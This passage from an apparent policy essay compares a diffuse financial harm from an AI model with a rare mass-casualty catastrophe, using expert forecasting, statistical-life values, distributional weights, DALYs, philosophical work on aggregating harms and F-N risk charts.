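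Nobody can check most of these forecasts in time to use the result. A good record of forecasting elections a year ahead is some evidence of judgement, but it doesn't show that a person can tell a risk of 1 in 1,000 from a risk of 1 in 100,000.

The way analysts combine experts' estimates can matter as much as the estimates themselves. Suppose five experts put the yearly chance of Harm B at 1 in 100,000 and four put it at 1 in 1,000. The median is 1 in 100,000, but the average is about 1 in 2,200, or 45 times as high. Using the median limits the effect of a single absurd estimate, but the result would also stay the same however high the four higher estimates were. That is a serious loss if those four experts know more than the other five.

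### What terrorism insurance can contribute

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many people thought terrorism was uninsurable because past losses were so little help in predicting future ones. The US government responded with a programme that pays most of the losses above a certain level. Since 2016 the Treasury has also described an imaginary attack each year and collected insurers' estimates of what it would cost them. The 2026 scenario combines a plane exploding over data centres in Virginia with a cyberattack on a large cloud computing company. One modelled attack on nuclear power plants had estimated losses of more than $240 billion.

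*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes a similar exercise for AI. Insurers already know how to estimate the damage from an epidemic or a failed power grid, and much of that damage would be the same with or without AI. The terrorism programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year. Carpenter and colleagues accept that an AI disaster might be global or set off further disasters, which would make it much harder to price than a bomb in one city.

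The exercise estimates how bad an attack would be, but not how likely it is. A $240 billion loss has an expected loss of $2.4 billion a year if its yearly chance is 1 in 100, and $24 million if the chance is 1 in 10,000. Insurance prices are also a poor guide to the probability, because the government covers most of the worst losses and insurers don't need to charge for them. Someone comparing Harm A and Harm B would still need to estimate the probability with a chain of steps or a panel of experts.

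### Why a quiet record proves little

Losses are heavy-tailed when a few extreme events make up a large part of the total. Damage from wars, epidemics and cyberattacks is often heavy-tailed. People's heights are not, because no one is tall enough to change the average of a large group much.

Suppose a type of accident costs $1 billion in an ordinary year, but has a 1 in 100 chance each year of costing $500 billion instead. The true average is about $6 billion a year. A 20-year record has an 82% chance of containing no extreme year, in which case its average would be $1 billion. If it contained one extreme year, its average would be about $26 billion. So a 20-year average is usually much too low and occasionally much too high.

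Computer worms show how much luck can affect the record of past damage. Halstead and Righetti estimate that the WannaCry worm did about $1 billion of damage in 2017 and the NotPetya worm about $10 billion. WannaCry stopped after seven hours because its makers had accidentally included a way to switch it off. The researchers think such worms could have done around $100 billion of damage with modest changes to the code. Some feared events have even less precedent. A report by Matthew van der Merwe, summarised in GovAI's *Threat Modeling*, considers a cyberattack that would cut off power to around 100 million people for about a week, which would be roughly 10,000 times as disruptive as any recorded cyberattack on a power grid.

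According to statisticians' rule of three, if an event has not occurred in n independent trials, the upper 95% bound on its probability per trial is about 3/n. This is because, if the event has probability p in each trial, the chance of n trials without it is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when p is close to 3/n, and lower when p is higher.

If an AI model refuses all 3,000 dangerous requests in a test, its true failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,000, or 1,000 failures in a million requests. This estimate assumes the test requests resemble real ones, but attackers look for the requests most likely to work.

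For catastrophes, the rule of three is even less reassuring. In the four years since OpenAI released ChatGPT, no AI system has caused an event like Harm B. The rule is too rough for so few trials, but the exact calculation gives an upper bound of 53% a year. Nobody thinks the risk is that high, but the record alone can't rule it out. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 a year would take about 30,000 years without such an event. Counting users instead of years doesn't help, because 500 million people using the same model are not 500 million independent trials of whether it contributes to an epidemic. The model also keeps changing, so a safe year with an old version is weak evidence about a new one.

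Aviation has a similar problem. Campos and colleagues note that US rules require fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Proving this from flight data alone would take 3 billion hours without a catastrophe, so engineers have to rely on tests of parts and models of how failures combine.

### How the estimates can tilt the comparison

Each method can favour either harm, depending on how analysts use it.

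| Evidence | Makes the harm look too large if | Makes the harm look too small if |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence among users | Analysts blame the system for every case | Detectors miss cases, or the system makes existing problems worse without adding new cases |
| Reports and incident databases | Analysts overcorrect for missing reports | Victims don't notice or don't report |
| Chain of steps | Experts picture a vivid scenario and overrate each step | Analysts leave out other routes, or treat linked steps as independent |
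| Expert forecasts | People who worry about the risk are more likely to join the panel | Analysts use the median and a minority has good reasons for alarm |
| Insurance scenarios | Readers forget that the scenario may be very unlikely | The disaster spreads beyond the scenario |
| Past average | The record happens to include an extreme event | The record is short and quiet |

Diffuse harms usually have better data than rare catastrophes, which can lead a committee to give them too much weight or too little. The committee may trust the $1.5 billion estimate for Harm A because it comes from a survey, and dismiss the 1 in 10,000 probability for Harm B as a guess. Or it may compare a cautious, proven minimum for Harm A with the worst plausible case for Harm B. Both habits mix different kinds of estimate. A fairer comparison uses an average for both harms and gives a range for each.

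Suppose the survey behind Harm A could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, putting the true loss between $750 million and $3 billion a year. Harm B, estimated from the chain of steps, costs between $8 million and $2.1 billion. Harm A is larger over most of these ranges, but Harm B is larger if Harm A's true cost is near the bottom of its range and Harm B's is near the top. An analyst with a limited budget would probably do better to study the weakest step in Harm B's chain than to survey another thousand users about Harm A, because the high estimate for Harm B is about 260 times the low one, compared with four times for Harm A.

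## Adding up harms to different people

Harm A is measured in dollars and Harm B in deaths, so even perfect estimates would not show which is larger. The additive method converts both to the same unit, usually money or years of healthy life, and adds up everyone's losses. The total does not depend on how widely the losses are spread, so one person losing $1 million counts the same as a million people losing $1 each. The method gives a clear answer for the invented case, but many philosophers think that adding up small harms this way can give badly wrong answers.

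### The value of a statistical life

The value of a statistical life is the amount of money that cost-benefit analysts assign to preventing one expected death. They derive it from what people pay for small reductions in their risk of dying. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $142 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying this year. Removing that risk would prevent one death on average, and together they would pay $14.2 million. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $14.2 million as the current figure, compared with $9.1 million for 2012. The department adjusts the figure for changes in prices and incomes.

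British officials use a much lower figure. Transport Scotland's *Cost per casualty by severity for GB* puts the average cost of a road death at about £2.4 million, a serious injury at £271,000 and a slight injury at nearly £21,000. Part of the gap comes from the method, since the US figure relies on studies of the extra pay workers get for dangerous jobs, while the British one relies largely on surveys of what people say they would pay for safety. British officials also already add up small harms against deaths, since in their figures about 115 slight injuries cost as much as one death.

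The name "value of a statistical life" misleads people. *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's guide to judging public spending, explains that the British equivalent is the value of a small change in risk, not of a life. It adds that leaving this value out would in effect treat safety as worth nothing, and that nobody should use the value in an emergency or rescue.

The table shows the calculation for the invented case, using the $13 million per death assumed earlier. The last row assumes that all 500 million users share the risk of Harm B equally.

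| | Harm A | Harm B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of victims a year | 10 million | 10 (100,000 × 1 in 10,000) |
| Value of each loss | $150 | $13 million |
| Expected cost a year | $1.5 billion | $130 million |
| Expected cost per user | $3 | 26 cents |

The UK government recommends testing a result like this with a switching value, which is how far a number would have to move to change the conclusion. Harm B would equal Harm A if each death were valued at $150 million, or if Harm B's yearly chance were about 1 in 870. No official figure for a death is close to $150 million. Some analysts would use a higher value for children, but this is disputed. A Federal Register notice (2026) cites objections to a US proposal to double the adult figure for children, including the economist Kip Viscusi's comment that it had "no sound rationale". Doubling the value would raise Harm B to only $260 million.

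The result is therefore more sensitive to the probability than to the price of a life, since modest errors in the chain of steps could push Harm B's yearly chance past 1 in 870. The sum also gives no extra weight to deaths that happen together and does not discount later harms.

### Who loses and who gains

The $1.5 billion may be too high for another reason. If users lose $150 each in unnecessary bank charges, the banks gain most of the money. Economists call this a transfer, and in a standard cost-benefit analysis the loss and the gain cancel out. The UK government treats taxes, subsidies and redundancy payments this way. If the banks kept 95% of the money as profit, the net cost of Harm A would be $75 million, which is less than that of Harm B.

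An analyst who records the full $1.5 billion has therefore decided not to count the banks' gains. This choice is easier to defend for fraud than for legal, avoidable charges, because few people think a thief's gain makes up for the victim's loss.

Distributional weights offer a partial answer. They count a dollar for more if it belongs to someone poor, because an extra dollar usually matters more to a person who has few of them. The UK government uses this formula:

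weight = (national median income ÷ the group's median income)^1.3

The power of 1.3 is an estimate, based on international evidence, of how quickly extra money loses value to people as they get richer. Officials adjust incomes for household size before applying this power.

| Median income of the people who lose $150 | Weight | Weighted cost of Harm A |
|---|---|---|
| Half the national median | 2.46 | $3.7 billion |
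| The national median | 1 | $1.5 billion |
| Twice the national median | 0.41 | $0.6 billion |

Weights can turn a transfer back into a loss. Suppose the people who lose money have half the national median income, the banks' shareholders have twice the median, and the shareholders gain every dollar lost. The unweighted cost is zero. With weights, the loss is $3.7 billion and the gain is $0.6 billion, so the cost is about $3.1 billion. The UK government requires officials to show both the weighted and unweighted totals whenever they use weights, which is sensible because the whole cost in this example comes from the weights.

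People with more money will pay more for safety, so estimates of the value of a statistical life rise with income. *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* (Pega, Momen and colleagues, 2026) concludes that analysts must also examine how benefits and costs fall on different populations. Using the same $13 million value for everyone already gives poor people's lives more weight than their own spending on safety would. An analyst who then multiplied that value by a distributional weight would partly repeat this correction.

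### Years of healthy life

Health researchers often avoid money and use the disability-adjusted life-year, or DALY. One DALY is the loss of one year of healthy life:

DALYs = years of life lost + (years lived with a condition × its disability weight)

The disability weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. The Global Burden of Disease study, the main international source of these weights, gives a tension headache a weight of 0.037. Dying 40 years early counts as 40 DALYs, and an hour-long headache counts as about four millionths of a DALY. On these figures, about 9.5 million such headaches are as bad as one such death.

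If each victim of Harm B would lose 40 years of life, its expected toll is 400 DALYs a year. Harm A causes no DALYs if the people who lose $150 stay healthy. But if each of them spends one day in mild anxiety, with a disability weight of 0.03, Harm A's total is about 820 DALYs, roughly twice that of Harm B. The ranking depends on how long people worry about losing $150, which a company is unlikely to have measured.

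British officials more often use the quality-adjusted life-year, or QALY, which measures healthy years gained instead of lost. NICE, the body that judges whether treatments are worth buying for the National Health Service in England, now uses a threshold of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY. At that rate, 40 healthy years are worth £1 million to £1.4 million, or roughly half the official cost of a road death. NICE's figure has a different purpose, which is to guide spending from a limited health budget, but an analyst who switched between the two figures could halve or double the value placed on Harm B without noticing.

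### One person's pain against a crowd's

Some people think that exchanging a life for 9.5 million headaches proves the method wrong. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon gave the best-known example in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). Electrical equipment has fallen on Jones in the transmitter room of a television station, crushing his hand and giving him very painful shocks. Rescuers can free him only by turning off the transmitter for 15 minutes during a World Cup match with a huge audience. If they wait an hour for the match to end, his injuries will get no worse, but the shocks will continue.

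Scanlon thinks the rescuers should free Jones at once, however many people are watching. Adding up the harms gives the opposite answer if the audience is large enough. For example, if sparing Jones an hour of shocks is worth $100,000 and each viewer would lose 10 cents' worth of enjoyment, the rescuers should wait when more than 1 million people are watching. The philosopher Hart points out that the same reasoning applies even if the small harms are fleeting itches.

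Scanlon's explanation comes from contractualism, his theory that people should follow principles nobody could reasonably reject. Each person may object to a principle only on behalf of an individual, and no viewer can complain of anything worse than missing part of a match. The total loss of enjoyment may be enormous, but no one person experiences all of it. Similarly, the $1.5 billion loss in Harm A is spread across ten million people who each lose $150.

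A rule against ever adding up harms to different people is hard to accept, though. In *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, Francis (2024) considers a choice between saving one person from two broken legs and saving a million people from one broken leg each. Someone who considered only the worst injury to any one person would have to save the person facing two broken legs.

Alastair Norcross argued in *Comparing Harms* (1997) that enough headaches can outweigh a life. His argument moves through a series of harms, each slightly less serious than the last. Most people would accept that one death is less bad than some large number of people losing both legs, that this is less bad than a still larger number losing one leg, and so on down to a headache. If "less bad than" carries over from each step to the next, one death must be less bad than some number of headaches. For example, if there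 were five steps and each multiplied the number of people by 100, that number would be 10 billion.

Anyone who rejects the conclusion must reject one of the steps or deny that the comparisons carry over from one step to the next. Neither is easy, but the argument doesn't establish how many headaches are needed. With ten steps instead of five, the number would be 100 billion billion, more headaches than people have ever had.

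In a 2007 blog post, *Torture vs. Dust Specks*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky compared torturing one person for 50 years with putting a barely noticeable speck of dust in the eyes of 3^^^3 people. That number is a tower of more than 7 trillion threes, each the exponent of the one below it. Yudkowsky would choose the torture. He thinks this horrifies people largely because they can't feel the difference between a large number and an unimaginably large one.

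That explains why people might underrate the specks, but not why the specks should add up. A more practical argument for adding them comes from ordinary life. In *Limited Aggregation and Risk*, Lazar observes that people drive to the shops for popcorn, take painkillers that occasionally make drivers unwell, and plant trees beside roads because they look nice. Over a large population, each of these practices will eventually kill someone for the sake of small benefits, yet hardly anyone thinks they are wrong.

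### Limited aggregation

Limited aggregation is the view that small harms may be added up against a large one only if each is serious enough compared with the large one. Frances Kamm developed an early version in *Morality, Mortality* (1993). In one of her cases, a rescuer can save only one of two people, and saving one would leave time to cure a third person's sore throat. Kamm thinks the sore throat should not decide who lives, even as a tie-breaker.

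Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, sets out to explain two common judgements: that it is better to save many people from being permanently bedridden than to save one from death, and that it is better to save one from death than any number from a very minor harm. Tomlin (2017), in *On Limited Aggregation*, lays out Voorhoeve's principle in steps, which come to this:

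1. Everyone with something at stake has a claim to help.
2. A claim is stronger if the person has more to gain, or would be worse off without help.
3. A claim counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim competing with it.
4. The right choice satisfies the greatest total of the claims that count, weighted by their strength.

Under Voorhoeve's test, a person's claim counts against a stranger's life only if they would have no duty to give it up to save that stranger. People ought to put up with a headache to save a stranger's life, so they can't complain when a rescuer makes the same choice for them. They don't have to give up their legs, so the loss of their legs does count. A loss of $150 probably doesn't count against someone's certain death, because most people would say that someone who could save a drowning stranger for $150 ought to pay. It is less clear whether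 a loss of $15,000 counts.

The principle works less well with more than two options. Suppose one person will die, many will lose a leg, and a great many more will lose a finger. Under the principle, a leg counts against a life and a finger counts against a leg, but a finger doesn't count against a life. If the rescuer can save only the legs or the fingers, they should save the fingers. If saving the life also becomes possible, the fingers stop counting and the rescuer should save the legs, so the answer changes because of an option the rescuer won't choose. John Halstead argued in 2016 that the principle implies the rescuer should even be willing to pay to find out whether the life could be saved, despite knowing they won't save it either way.

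This problem could easily arise when a company ranks its risks. Adding a catastrophe to the list might reverse the order of two moderate harms, even if the company has no plan to work on the catastrophe.

Tomlin raised a related problem about mixed groups. Suppose a rescuer can either save Xavier's life, or save Yolanda from paralysis and a very large number of people from headaches. Paralysis is almost as bad as death, so it seems that enough headaches should make helping Yolanda's group the better choice, but under Voorhoeve's principle the headaches count for nothing.

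Joe Horton argues that all such views face a "fatal dilemma", because supporters of limited aggregation have to accept one of two odd results. In the first, a losing group can overtake a winning group even though the winning group has gained more new members with stronger claims. In the second, two groups each win their separate contests but lose the combined contest. Hart summarises both results in *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* and argues that the dilemma isn't fatal.

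Lazar avoids some of the difficulties by letting a group's claims count together when deciding what is relevant. If the legs outweigh the life and the life greatly outweighs a finger, then the legs outweigh the fingers too. If the comparisons form a cycle, he treats the options as tied and chooses the one that does the most good overall. He admits that some rankings still change, but suggests this may be reasonable because other people's needs affect what each person can fairly demand. This answer is respectable but would be difficult to write into a company's risk policy.

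### Judging a risk before or after the event

Nobody in Harm B is certain to die, so philosophers also need a way to compare a claim against a risk with a claim against a definite loss. Those who take the *ex ante* approach judge before the event, so the strength of a person's claim depends on the risk that person faces. Those who take the *ex post* approach judge by what eventually happens, and count a death as a death even if nobody can say in advance who will die.

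Johann Frick defended ex ante contractualism in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015). Francis describes the kind of case that supports him. A vaccine would protect 100 million children from a serious but non-fatal disease, but would give each child a one in a million chance of dying, so about 100 would die. Beforehand, the vaccine is in every child's interests, so nobody has reason to object. But if we judge it by the outcome, the children who died have a stronger complaint than any child who would have caught the disease without the vaccine, so someone who attends only to the strongest complaint would have to withhold it.

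The ex ante approach does less well when one person faces a large risk and many people face small ones. Francis imagines a lottery that will pick 800 of 8 million New Yorkers to be killed. A rescuer can save either those 800 or Ted, a Californian who is otherwise certain to die. The ex ante approach implies that the rescuer should save Ted, because each New Yorker has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying and so has a far weaker claim. Francis considers this plainly false.

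Frick agrees that the rescuer should save the 800. He treats individual complaints as only one part of morality and adds separate reasons to make people better off. Lazar objects that simply adding up those reasons would again let enough headaches outweigh a life. Francis suspects that if Frick could avoid this, he would no longer need the individual complaints.

Horton's more general reply, in *Aggregation, Complaints, and Risk* (2017), was that minimising the strongest individual complaint gives implausible results in some risky cases, whether one judges complaints before or after the event. Judging them beforehand can fail when decisions are repeated. Suppose a company makes 10,000 decisions a year, each of which saves one known person $5,000 and gives each of 10 million people a 1 in 10 million chance of dying. At $13 million per death, avoiding that risk is worth $1.30 to each of them,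 so the rule always favours the person with $5,000 at stake. But by the end of the year about 10,000 people have died. Each person has run a 1 in 1,000 risk of death for an average gain of $5, which is a very bad trade even when judged beforehand.

In *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, Rüger (2018) thinks contractualists should adopt the ex post approach instead. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* adds that the ex ante approach can't explain why victims of an acceptable risk should receive compensation. Most people would think the company should refund the people who lost $150, but it is unclear why it should if the assistant was a good bargain for every user beforehand.

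However, the ex post approach also has a problem, which Francis shows with another lottery. Ninety-nine million people each hold one of 100 million tickets, and anyone whose ticket comes up will die, so the chance of a death is 99%. Someone can either stop the lottery or prevent 99 million other people from breaking a finger. The ex post approach treats this lottery the same as one in which Ted holds all 99 million tickets, so the broken fingers don't count.

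If only one person had entered, with one ticket, almost everyone would prevent the broken fingers rather than the risk to that person. People drive to hospital with a broken finger even though every trip slightly endangers pedestrians. So the broken fingers would count against the risk to one entrant but stop counting once millions of others had entered, although no individual's risk had changed. Francis objects that this makes the strength of each person's claim depend on the number of people, which limited aggregation was supposed to prevent.

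Francis proposes that a small risk of death should always carry some weight against a certain death, but less weight the lower its probability. He applies this to a choice much like Harm B, between saving 100 Texans from certain death and removing a 1 in 10,000 chance that 8 million New Yorkers will all die. The first option saves 100 lives and the second saves 800 in expectation. Francis would protect the New Yorkers, whereas the usual versions of both the ex ante and ex post approaches favour saving the Texans.

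Steuwer (2021), in *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk*, suggests discounting a complaint only for objective risk, meaning real chance in the world, and not for risk that reflects someone's ignorance. Harm B would then be hard to assess, because much of the 1 in 10,000 figure probably reflects what analysts don't know about attackers and safeguards.

### What the views imply for Harm A and Harm B

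Suppose the assistant's developer can remove Harm A or Harm B this year, but not both. This invented example doesn't specify who would die in Harm B, so the table shows three possibilities, each with 10 expected deaths a year and an expected cost of $130 million. The table also uses the same $13 million per death to compare individual claims, which many of these philosophers would dispute.

| View | One possible disaster, with all users sharing the risk | One possible disaster, with the risk falling on 100,000 known people | Ten unknown users die every year |
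|---|---|---|---|
| Add everything | Remove A | Remove A | Remove A |
| Strongest single claim, ex ante | Remove A | Remove B | Remove A |
| Strongest single claim, ex post | Probably remove B | Probably remove B | Remove B |
| Limited aggregation, ex ante | Remove A | Probably remove A | Remove A |
| Limited aggregation, ex post | Probably remove A | Probably remove A | Remove B |
| Francis | Probably remove A | Probably remove A | Probably remove A |

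If all users share the risk, each has a 1 in 50 million chance of dying in a year, which is valued at 26 cents. Someone with a 2% chance of losing $150 has more at stake. But if the disaster could hit only the 100,000 people who live near one laboratory, each of them has a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, valued at $1,300. That is more than anyone loses in Harm A, so even a developer that doesn't add up harms to different people should protect them.

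Supporters of limited aggregation would probably still remove Harm A in that case. Few people think they must spend $150 to spare a stranger a 1 in 10,000 risk, so the $150 losses count, and there are 10 million of them. The answer changes when ten deaths are certain, at least on the ex post approach, because a $150 loss doesn't count against a certain death. Francis's reasoning about broken fingers suggests he would let the $150 losses count even then, although he doesn't discuss money.

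Doubts about adding up harms to different people are therefore a weaker reason to ignore Harm A than they first appear, because they are most persuasive when somebody is sure to die. Nearly all the catastrophes in company safety policies are unlikely in any given year. A developer that wanted to put Harm B first would do better to argue that the probability of Harm B is higher than 1 in 10,000.

### When nobody notices the harm

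Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that harms too slight for the affected person to detect should not be counted as zero. He imagined 1,000 torturers, each of whom turns up the pain of a single victim in 1,000 tiny steps until it is severe. They then change their method, so that each torturer presses a button that raises the pain of all 1,000 victims by one tiny step. The victims suffer just as much as before, but no torturer makes anyone's pain noticeably worse. Parfit concluded that the torturers still act wrongly, because together they cause great suffering.

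A similar thing could happen with ordinary software. Suppose a person uses 360 apps and features, and each keeps them awake ten seconds longer every night. Nobody would notice ten seconds, but all 360 delays add up to an hour. If this happened to 10 million people, they would lose 10 million hours of sleep a night. The official total would still be zero if each company rounded its own ten seconds down to zero.

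Julia Nefsky has questioned whether the harm done by a group gives any one member a reason to stop. If one company removes its feature, its users sleep ten seconds longer and feel just as tired. Shelly Kagan argues against this kind of worry that some small step must make a noticeable difference, because otherwise all the steps together couldn't. On this view, a company that can't tell which step matters should allow for the chance that its own does. Nefsky doubts that there has to be such a step, since tiredness may have no sharp boundaries. The dispute matters less to a regulator, who can restore the full hour of sleep by setting a rule for all 360 features.

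Parfit's example supports adding up many small harms to the same person, but not, by itself, small harms to different people. Each of his victims ends up in severe pain, so even Scanlon would accept that they have a strong complaint. Harm A resembles Parfit's example only if the same people lose money in many ways. Someone who lost $150 to each of 100 products would be $15,000 poorer, which might well count against a life.

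### What a money total leaves out

Money values usually come from what people pay, or say they would pay, to avoid a harm. They work poorly for harms that people don't know about. A user who doesn't notice that an assistant is steadily steering them towards worse jobs won't pay to stop it, so the analyst may record no loss. The UK government acknowledges that a product's market price is a poor guide when the product is worse for people than they realise. It also allows analysts to estimate effects from life-satisfaction surveys. These could in principle pick up a harm that nobody had identified, but an effect as small as Harm A's would be hard to detect.

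A total also treats losses of the same size as equal, whatever caused them. Suppose one person loses $150 because the assistant misread a table of charges, and another loses $150 because it gave worse advice to people with foreign names. Each loss adds $150 to Harm A. A refund would cancel both losses, but the second person could still reasonably feel insulted and might have a legal claim for discrimination. If the benefits were large enough, they would even justify continuing to discriminate under this method, which is why many people want rights to limit what a calculation can be used to justify.

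Loss of trust is difficult to measure because trust doesn't belong to anyone in particular. After losing $150, some users will stop believing the assistant when it is right, and a few may stop believing human advisers as well. An analyst could count the good advice they ignore as a harm, but would have to guess how much they ignored. Some loss of trust is also healthy if people had relied on the assistant too much.

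The UK government tells officials to describe effects they can't price and set them beside the total. It also suggests judging these effects with a switching value, the point at which the decision would change. Suppose a fraud detector would save $20 million a year but wrongly treat 40,000 disabled people as suspected cheats. By this calculation, the detector is worthwhile only if being wrongly suspected is less bad for each person than losing $500. The calculation can't show whether it is, but officials could ask disabled people before deciding.

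## Giving disasters extra weight

Adding up harms gives Harm B 10 expected deaths a year, the same as a fault that kills 10 users every year. Many people feel that one event killing 100,000 people is worse than 100,000 separate deaths. In *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, Rheinberger and Treich (2016) describe people as catastrophe averse if they give the single event more weight, and catastrophe accepting if they give it less.

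It seems to matter who would die together. The US president and vice-president don't travel on the same plane, because a crash could kill both. The economist Thomas Schelling reached the opposite conclusion about families. Suppose a family of four can choose among four planes, and they know that one is defective but not which. Each person has a 1 in 4 chance of dying however the family splits up. But flying together almost removes the risk that some of them will survive to mourn the others.

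### How much weight would change the answer?

One way to add weight is to raise the death toll, N, to a power before multiplying by the value of a statistical life:

weighted cost = probability × N^power × $13 million

A power of 1 gives the ordinary sum. Harm A kills nobody, so it still costs $1.5 billion a year whatever the power.

| Power | Separate deaths that count as much as 100,000 together | Harm B's weighted cost a year | Yearly chance at which Harm B equals Harm A |
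|---|---|---|---|
| 0.84 | 16,000 | $21 million | 1 in 140 |
| 1 | 100,000 | $130 million | 1 in 870 |
| 1.21 | 1.1 million | $1.5 billion | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1.5 | 32 million | $41 billion | 1 in 270,000 |
| 2 | 10 billion | $13 trillion | 1 in 87 million |

With an assumed chance of 1 in 10,000, Harm B equals Harm A if the power is 1.21, which makes each death in the disaster count as much as about 11 separate deaths. A smaller weight is enough if the disaster is also more likely. If its chance were four times as high and each death in it counted as much as three separate deaths, Harm B would be slightly larger than Harm A.

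Even these modest powers imply trades that few people would accept if the deaths were the only harm. Someone who uses a power of 1.5 must think it better for 31 million people to die separately than for 100,000 to die together. With a power of 2, the 100,000 deaths count as much as 10 billion separate ones, more than the number of people alive.

### Limits on a chart

Regulators of dangerous industries often deal with large accidents by setting limits instead of calculating a weighted cost. They use an F-N curve, which plots the yearly frequency, F, of accidents that kill N or more people against N, with both axes logarithmic. They draw a limit line on the chart, and a plant fails if its curve goes above the line at any point.

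The usual formula for the line, given in TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, is:

F(N) ≤ C ÷ N^α

C sets the height of the line and α sets its steepness. If α is 1, the line has a slope of −1, and accidents that kill ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. Høj points out in *F-N Criterion lines* that F × N is then the same everywhere on the line. If α is 2, the slope is −2, and those larger accidents must be 100 times rarer. TU Delft calls a slope of −1 risk neutral and −2 risk averse. The steeper line corresponds to a power of 2 in the earlier table.

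The long-standing Dutch guideline for chemical plants has a slope of −2. It allows a chance of 1 in 100,000 a year for accidents that kill at least 10 people, but only 1 in 10 million for accidents that kill at least 100. The 1975 study of US reactor risk used F-N curves to compare reactor accidents with fires, air crashes and dam failures.

F-N charts are also the most widely used criteria of this kind among authorities that explicitly consider risk in decisions about dams, according to *Tolerability of societal risk criteria*. The US Bureau of Reclamation uses a variant called an f-N chart, where officials plot the probability of a particular failure (f) against the deaths it would cause. This way, they don't have to combine all accidents above a given size.

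The limits vary widely. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites a survey in which the acceptable chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion a year. British officials consider a chance of 1 in 10,000 unacceptable when companies transport dangerous substances. Swiss officials consider even 1 in a billion unacceptable for fixed installations and tunnels.

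Harm B would be unacceptable on such a chart. Its chance of killing at least 1,000 people is 1 in 10,000 a year, exactly the level the British officials reject. Extending their limit to 100,000 deaths with a slope of −1 gives 1 in a million a year, which Harm B exceeds by a factor of 100. With a slope of −2, the limit is 1 in 100 million, which Harm B exceeds by a factor of 10,000. Harm A doesn't appear on the chart because it kills nobody.

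Yet Harm B would fall well below a limit on the risk to each individual. Koessler and colleagues found that many regulators set this limit at a 1 in a million chance of death a year. If all users share Harm B's risk equally, each faces a 1 in 50 million chance. A regulator can therefore find the risk negligible for each user but unacceptable for society.

### Problems with the limit lines

Evans and Verlander (1997), in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?*, object that these limits are inconsistent and can lead to unreasonable conclusions, because a regulator looks only at the point where a plant does worst compared with the line and ignores how much risk the plant poses at other points.

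The next table gives an invented example with a slope of −1. Every accident at the first plant kills exactly 100 people. Each accident at the second plant kills 1, 10, 100 or 1,000.

| | Limit on yearly chance | First plant | Second plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or more deaths | 1 in 100 | 1.2 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 10 or more deaths | 1 in 1,000 | 1.2 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100 or more deaths | 1 in 10,000 | 1.2 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
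| 1,000 or more deaths | 1 in 100,000 | None | 1 in 100,000 |
| **Expected deaths a year** | | 0.012 | 0.037 |
| **Result** | | Fails | Passes |

The regulator rejects the first plant because it is slightly over the limit for 100 deaths. The second plant passes, although it has three times the expected deaths and a single accident there could kill ten times as many people. Someone who wanted to avoid disasters would surely prefer to live near the first.

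Evans and Verlander instead recommend minimising expected disutility, which is expected harm with each accident weighted by how bad it is. The weights can still treat large accidents as especially bad, as the powers in the earlier table do, but every accident counts towards the total. This seems clearly better in theory, though a limit line is easier to enforce because the regulator doesn't have to defend a particular power.

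### Why avoiding disasters can be unfair

In 1980 Ralph Keeney, a decision analyst, proved that a preference for avoiding catastrophes conflicts with a preference for spreading risk fairly. Suppose a dangerous job will cause one death on average, and a manager can divide the risk between two workers in either of these ways:

- **Equal shares:** each worker has a separate 50% chance of dying, so there is a 25% chance that both die and a 25% chance that neither does.
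- **Unequal shares:** one worker will certainly die and the other is safe.

Both workers can die only if they share the risk equally, so a manager who cares most about avoiding the larger accident should send one of them to certain death, which most people would find appalling.

Rheinberger and Treich describe an experiment with the same structure. A public health officer has too little serum to protect 100 islanders fully. Giving everyone the same dose leaves each with a 10% chance of dying. Giving all the serum to the 50 northerners leaves them with a 5% chance of dying and the 50 southerners with a 15% chance. Both plans lead to 10 expected deaths, but equal doses make a very high death toll slightly more likely. Even so, 52 of the 53 people in the experiment chose equal doses.

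Keeney assumed that each person's risk was independent of everyone else's. This isn't true of Harm B, where all the deaths happen in one event. Still, companies can face a similar conflict when they release a model. Releasing it in one country first prevents a hidden fault from reaching everyone at once, but it exposes that country's users to risks that others avoid.

A concern for equal outcomes can favour a shared disaster. Suppose one coin toss decides whether two people both live or both die, and another decides which one of them dies. The expected number of deaths is the same, but only the first toss guarantees the same outcome for both people. Most standard formulas that economists use to judge social welfare treat the two tosses as equally good. Rheinberger and Treich explain that a formula sensitive to catastrophe has to give up another attractive property, namely that the wellbeing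 of people whom a policy doesn't affect doesn't change whether the policy is worthwhile.

### What people say they prefer

In 1975 the US nuclear regulator wrote that the public seemed to accept many small accidents more readily than rare, severe ones, even if the small accidents did much more harm in total. Most later surveys suggest the opposite. Rheinberger and Treich list 19 sets of results from studies in which people made choices about other people's lives. Thirteen point to catastrophe acceptance, three to aversion, and three are mixed.

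In one of these studies, 222 people considered whether 25 to 30 deaths in a single accident on the London Underground were worse than the same number in separate accidents. The single accident was worse according to 20% of them, while 67% thought the separate accidents were. In another study, more than 70% of several hundred students would rather reduce the frequency of accidents that kill one person than of accidents that kill 300.

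The power of 0.84 in the earlier table comes from one of Rheinberger's experiments on road accidents. Participants gave more weight to how often accidents happened than to how many people died in them. They also thought officials should be held responsible for many small accidents, but saw rare, large ones as random. So they may have preferred to prevent small accidents partly because those seemed to be somebody's fault.

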